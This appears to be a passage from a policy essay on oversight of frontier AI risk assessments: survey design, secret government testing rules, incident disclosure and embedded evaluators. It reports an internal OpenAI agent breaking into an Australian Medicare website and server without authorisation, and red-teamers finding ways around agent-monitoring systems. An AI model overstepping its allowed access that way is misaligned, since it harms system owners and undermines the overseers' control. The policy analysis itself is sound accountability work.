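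The form was also a problem. Its lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported complete agreement that the threshold hadn't been met. The opening lines told employees that the company would use the survey to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and one table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for probabilities below 1%.

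METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. A reviewer assessing an unreleased model would have no record of public use to consider, so confidential evidence would matter much more.

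### A testing framework nobody can read

The US government has kept even its rules for testing frontier models secret. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models before release. By early August the White House said the framework was finished, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework.

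Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, then sued. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the government handed over 132 pages in September, but that these revealed very little. The two sides then agreed to narrow the request to the framework itself, its legal basis, the names of the "trusted partners" taking part, and the terms on which companies could join a related clearinghouse.

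The government released nothing in its answer, dated 30 October and widely reported in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and claimed that they couldn't safely separate out any part for publication. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which the government withheld under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws and privileged government communications.

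A government has reasonable grounds for hiding parts of such a framework. A company that knew the exact tests might train its model to pass them, and an enemy could learn which weaknesses worried the government. But these reasons don't easily explain why the public can't know which companies take part or which law authorises the scheme. Trade secrets are a weak excuse too, since the government wrote the rules itself.

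Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what it means for a model to have passed. The government might have required the company to fix a serious danger before release, or it might have run two tests and asked for no changes. It would also be hard to catch an official helping a favoured company or punishing a disliked one.

The lawsuit has at least produced an index of the withheld records, with dates, titles and the legal reason for each refusal. A judge can inspect the documents in private and decide whether those reasons are valid. This is slow, but it gives someone outside the administration the power to disagree with a refusal.

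### Three months before Australia knew

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved both public and non-public data, although OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to Australia's parliament to reconstruct who knew about it and when:

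| Dates, Australian time | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had the evidence in its logs but apparently hadn't noticed it |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach but hadn't told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The warning moved slowly from a public inbox to the prime minister's office |

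Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). But confidentiality accounts for only about a third of the delay. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed billions of agent runs and found the breach. A strict duty to report known incidents wouldn't have helped during the 54 days before that discovery, but better monitoring might have.

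The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because the agent had found a way to make a government server run its instructions without a password, and Services Australia, the agency responsible, couldn't fix a flaw it didn't know about. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and later said that Altman hadn't mentioned the breach.

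OpenAI then sent its warning to an inbox for public tips that staff checked once a day. Services Australia didn't open it for almost 36 hours, and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Officials also worried that the company might announce the breach before the government was ready. A confidential warning sent in good faith can therefore still fail if the two sides haven't agreed in advance who should receive it.

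California's law probably wouldn't have sped up reporting. Its 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident starts when the company discovers the incident, and most of the law's definitions of such an incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to California, not Australia.

The Australian government eventually allowed much more scrutiny than the US government did. After a senator asked for the correspondence, the responsible minister released almost 100 pages of it in November. They showed that the government had caused delays, as had OpenAI.

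### Ways to check a confidential assessment

An organiser can let outsiders check a confidential assessment without publishing all the evidence. Every way of doing this makes participants somewhat less candid, because people are more careful when they expect someone to examine what they said.

| Method | What outsiders gain | Cost in candour |
|---|---|---|
| Public report with a sealed annex | They can see which claims depend on hidden evidence | Authors may write cautiously if a court could open the annex |
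| Reviewer's statement on redactions | They learn whether the hidden evidence changes the conclusion | Low for staff, but the company may leave awkward facts out of the report entirely |
| Individual estimates under code numbers | They can see how much panellists disagree | High on a small panel, where colleagues may guess who is who |
| Published conflicts of interest | They can look for bias | High for employees whose managers don't know they took part |
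| Recorded dissent | They know whether the panel was unanimous | Low if dissenters can stay unnamed, higher if they must sign |
| Fixed release date | They can later compare the evidence with events | High if the release includes names, since careers outlast most trade secrets |
| Second team with the same access | They learn whether other experts reach the same conclusion | Moderate, because more people know what each employee said |

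A sealed annex is useful only if nobody can change it unnoticed. The organiser can make changes detectable with a hash function, which turns a file into a short string of characters. If someone alters one letter of the file, the function produces a different string. The organiser publishes the original string alongside the report, and anyone who opens the annex years later can run the function again and check that the two strings match. If the annex is very short, an outsider could work out its contents by running the function on many possible texts until one produces the published string, so the organiser should add a long random number to the file before hashing it.

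Reviewers could also report more precisely how much redactions matter. A reviewer would first read the public version and write down a risk estimate, then read the sealed evidence and make a second estimate. If the estimate rose from 2% to 2.5%, readers could mostly rely on the public report, but if it rose to 10%, they would know that the report was misleading, even without learning why. The company might object to publishing the second estimate, so it would have to agree to publication before the reviewer saw anything.

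A report can disclose conflicts of interest by group instead of by name. It could state that four of its twelve panellists own shares in a frontier AI company, and that their median estimate was 3% while the others' was 9%. But if only one panellist owned shares, this breakdown would reveal that person's estimate.

A fixed release date works best for technical evidence. An organiser could agree that redactions expire after two years unless an independent reviewer extends them. The names of employees who criticised their managers should stay secret for much longer, since publishing transcripts seems to have made the Federal Reserve's committee more guarded, even with a five-year delay.

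A second assessment team can find mistakes the first missed. If each team has a 60% chance of noticing a serious flaw, and their mistakes are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one will notice it. But if the company gives both teams the same misleading summary, they will probably make the same mistake. The second team should therefore be able to ask for raw logs and choose which employees to interview. A regulator or the first team's critics could select the second team, so that the company doesn't choose both teams.

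Two competent teams may also disagree. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. Publishing both conclusions would be more honest than averaging them, particularly if each team explained which evidence led it to a different answer.

Exposing people reduces candour more than exposing data does. An organiser who wants frank answers from employees should therefore start by checking documents and reasoning, and publish personal details only when readers need them to judge bias.

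### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies' main arguments for limiting outside access are trade secrets, security and the risk of lawsuits, which also discourage incident reports. These arguments are strongest for training methods and unfixed vulnerabilities. They are much weaker for whistleblowing policies because, as AIWI notes, those policies describe procedures and legal guarantees, not trade secrets.

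Every outside organisation that holds company information is another target for thieves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with the most sensitive material limited to small groups of staff. Even so, attackers stole a key from METR in 2026 that gave access to public AI models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

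Critics worry that reviewers can't verify what companies tell them. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* calls METR's reviews a good answer to people who ask what would happen if developers lied about their safety tests. For its first review, METR (2025) read internal documents and interviewed key Anthropic employees. This makes lying harder, but a reviewer who sees only what the company provides could still miss an experiment that nobody mentions.

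Evaluators who work inside a company could read raw logs, attend meetings, and ask engineers why a test had disappeared from a report. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried a brief version of this. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for ways around Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities that the company's staff had apparently missed. Another METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI in 2026, with similar results.

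Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed making such access compulsory in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan would place evaluators inside frontier companies, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait could give evaluators time to examine a model before it helped build its successors. METR could not do this in its first reviews of Opus 4.6, which were published after the model's release.

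David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to suit itself. Large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones. If a team cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.02% of revenue at a company with $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million. A revenue threshold could spare small companies this expense. SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

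Evaluators could also lose their independence. People who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see its problems as the staff do, and may hope to work there one day. For this reason, the US nuclear regulator moves the inspectors it stations at power plants to a different plant after several years. AI evaluators could rotate between companies, though each would then know one company's secrets while working at a rival. They could also be banned from working for the companies they inspect, or owning shares in them, until some time after they leave the role. This would give them less reason to be lenient, but would make it harder to hire experts.

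Employees may also say less to an evaluator who can stop a project. An engineer who casually mentions a failed test might cause a 90-day delay and anger many colleagues. Separating the two jobs, as in aviation, could help. Evaluators would collect information and publish their findings, and a separate government body would decide whether to block training. Engineers would still know that their remarks might lead to a delay, but the evaluator could keep their names from both the company and the regulator.

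An AI risk assessment can't be held to account if the company can remove an evaluator it dislikes or block the report. The company needs a chance to point out trade secrets and security risks before publication, but an independent person can decide whether each proposed redaction is justified. A general veto would give the company far more power than it needs to protect its secrets.
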